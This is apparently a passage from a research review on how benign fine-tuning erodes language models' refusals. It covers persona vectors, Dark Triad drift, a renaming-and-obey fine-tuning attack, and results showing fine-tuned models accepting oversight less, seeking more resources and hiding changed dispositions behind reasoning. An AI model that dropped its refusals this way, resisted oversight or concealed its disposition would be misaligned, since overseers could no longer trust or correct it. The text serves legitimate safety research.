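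The other weakness, which matters more for lost refusals, is that an obedient agent that answers ordinary requests competently may be close to the default assistant on this axis, as consultants and reviewers are. Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the axis, with cosines of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. A model could therefore lose its refusals while hardly moving along the axis. A large shift after fine-tuning would be good evidence of a new persona, but a small shift or none wouldn't rule out a persona that resembles the default assistant in everything except what it is willing to do.

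Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It generates answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the difference between their average activations is the vector. Arditi and colleagues took the same kind of difference for refusal. Researchers can then measure how far fine-tuning moved a model along the vector, or add a multiple of it to the model's activations to strengthen or weaken the trait.

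These vectors may not be fully separate from refusal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering with persona vectors also affected safety behavior, usually for the better, with one exception for sycophancy in Llama. A fine-tuned model's movement along a persona vector might therefore partly reflect its lost refusals. If so, counting that movement as independent evidence that its character had changed would be circular.

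Both kinds of measurement suggest that a model can change persona without learning anything new. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions of variation in Gemma's base model as in its chat model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that representations of traits form early in pre-training and persist through later training. If the characters already exist in the model, a few updates could be enough to select a different one. The paper also notes that researchers use "persona", "trait", "character" and "role" interchangeably, so two studies of persona drift may be measuring different things.

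### Persona drift under ordinary fine-tuning

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires rather than activations to measure persona drift after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. The questions cover the Dark Triad, psychologists' term for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The score is the probability a model gives to answers that fit those traits.

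The researchers trained models with LoRA on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using six training objectives and 25,000 to 800,000 tokens of data. With up to about 200,000 tokens, most changes in the Dark Triad score were too small to distinguish from noise. At 400,000 tokens and above, the objectives differed clearly. Standard fine-tuning on the mathematics problems raised the score most. Two objectives produced no measurable drift. One penalizes departures from the original model's predictions, and the other, called ORPO, combines imitation of good answers with a comparison between good and bad ones.

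The timing suggests that this kind of drift doesn't cause the early loss of refusals. He et al. weakened Llama-2's refusals with five passes over 100 harmless examples. Those examples would have to average 800 tokens each for the training to reach 400,000 tokens, and Alpaca's are much shorter. Qi et al. fine-tuned on dialogue summaries and saw most of the damage within ten updates. Refusals can evidently disappear long before a model shows measurable drift on these questionnaires. However, the earlier experiments trained all of the weights, and LoRA may slow both the loss of refusals and the drift.

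The choice of questionnaire limits this argument. An obedient agent needn't be manipulative or narcissistic, so a model could take on that character without scoring higher on the Dark Triad. A questionnaire about servility, or about willingness to act against one's own principles, would better test whether benign fine-tuning might have this effect.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how often jailbreak prompts succeeded, and this didn't always change along with persona drift. Inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training examples, produced about as much persona drift as standard fine-tuning but left the models less vulnerable to attack at large training budgets. The objective that penalized departures from the original model prevented persona drift but had the highest average attack success rate on the mathematics task, 11.5 percent, compared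 with 8.5 percent for standard fine-tuning. That average covers all training budgets and conflicts with the paper's description of standard fine-tuning as consistently more vulnerable. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that persona drift causes the loss of safety.

The objectives also differed in what information they gave the model. ORPO's comparisons included unsafe answers marked as bad, which standard fine-tuning didn't include. That can't be the whole reason for ORPO's stability, because another objective used unsafe answers in the same way and still produced drift. But it does mean that comparing ORPO with standard fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

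A second study, Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), compared harmless and harmful data by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with either correct or subtly harmful answers. Kaplan then tested whether the model declined to expand its own resources, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests. The table gives the share of acceptable answers with reasoning switched on.

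| Test | Original | Correct advice | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to expand its own resources | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Accepts human oversight | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Refuses harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |

Correct advice hardly affected the first two traits, while refusals fell by 8.5 points. The mechanism explanation predicts this pattern for benign fine-tuning. But the result is suggestive at best, because the refusal test had only 35 questions and a drop of that size is within its margin of error.

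Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide a changed disposition. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model scored 1.2 points lower on the first trait than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30.4 points lower. Readings of the model's internal traits also shifted steadily as the share of harmful answers grew.

This matters for the helpful-only tests because the main comparisons by Khursheed, Sosis and colleagues used reasoning. They report that their own models showed more misalignment and other problems without reasoning. Simple anti-refusal training may therefore have changed the models' character more than the main results suggest, and the constitution may have fixed less.

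The effect of fine-tuning may also depend on the model's starting point. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7 percent before further fine-tuning. Training it on harmless human-written data, or on synthetic examples of gaming a reward, raised the score to as much as three times that level. Harmless data may have little effect on the character of a model with intact safety training but a larger effect on one that has already lost its refusals.

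### Identity-shifted models

Nobody appears to have run these tests on a model trained on the ten renaming examples. The helpful-only results may not predict the outcome, because those models learned from harmful requests with harmful answers and mostly had far more training. The renaming examples contain no harmful answers, but they do include a speaker who explicitly promises to obey, which most anti-refusal data lacks.

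A reader of the helpful-only study informally reported a week of similar experiments in which plain instructions caused much less misalignment than compliant answers that sounded openly obedient or enthusiastic. If that holds up, the renaming examples, though harmless in content, might change a model's character more than a neutral set of compliant answers would.

A researcher could easily run the regret test on such a model, once under the training prompt and once under an ordinary one. If the model expressed regret in both cases, that would be evidence against its having become the obedient agent. Regret only under the ordinary prompt would suggest a role tied to the training context. If the model expressed no regret in either case, the researcher would still have to check that it hadn't just learned to begin every reply by agreeing.

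The test with a prompt that asks for refusals needs more care because the renaming prompt already orders the model to obey the user. If a second order told it to refuse, the result would depend on which order the model followed. A cleaner test would keep the new name but replace the order to obey the user with a system prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests. An agent that had learned obedience should then refuse, while a model whose refusal process was disabled should keep answering.
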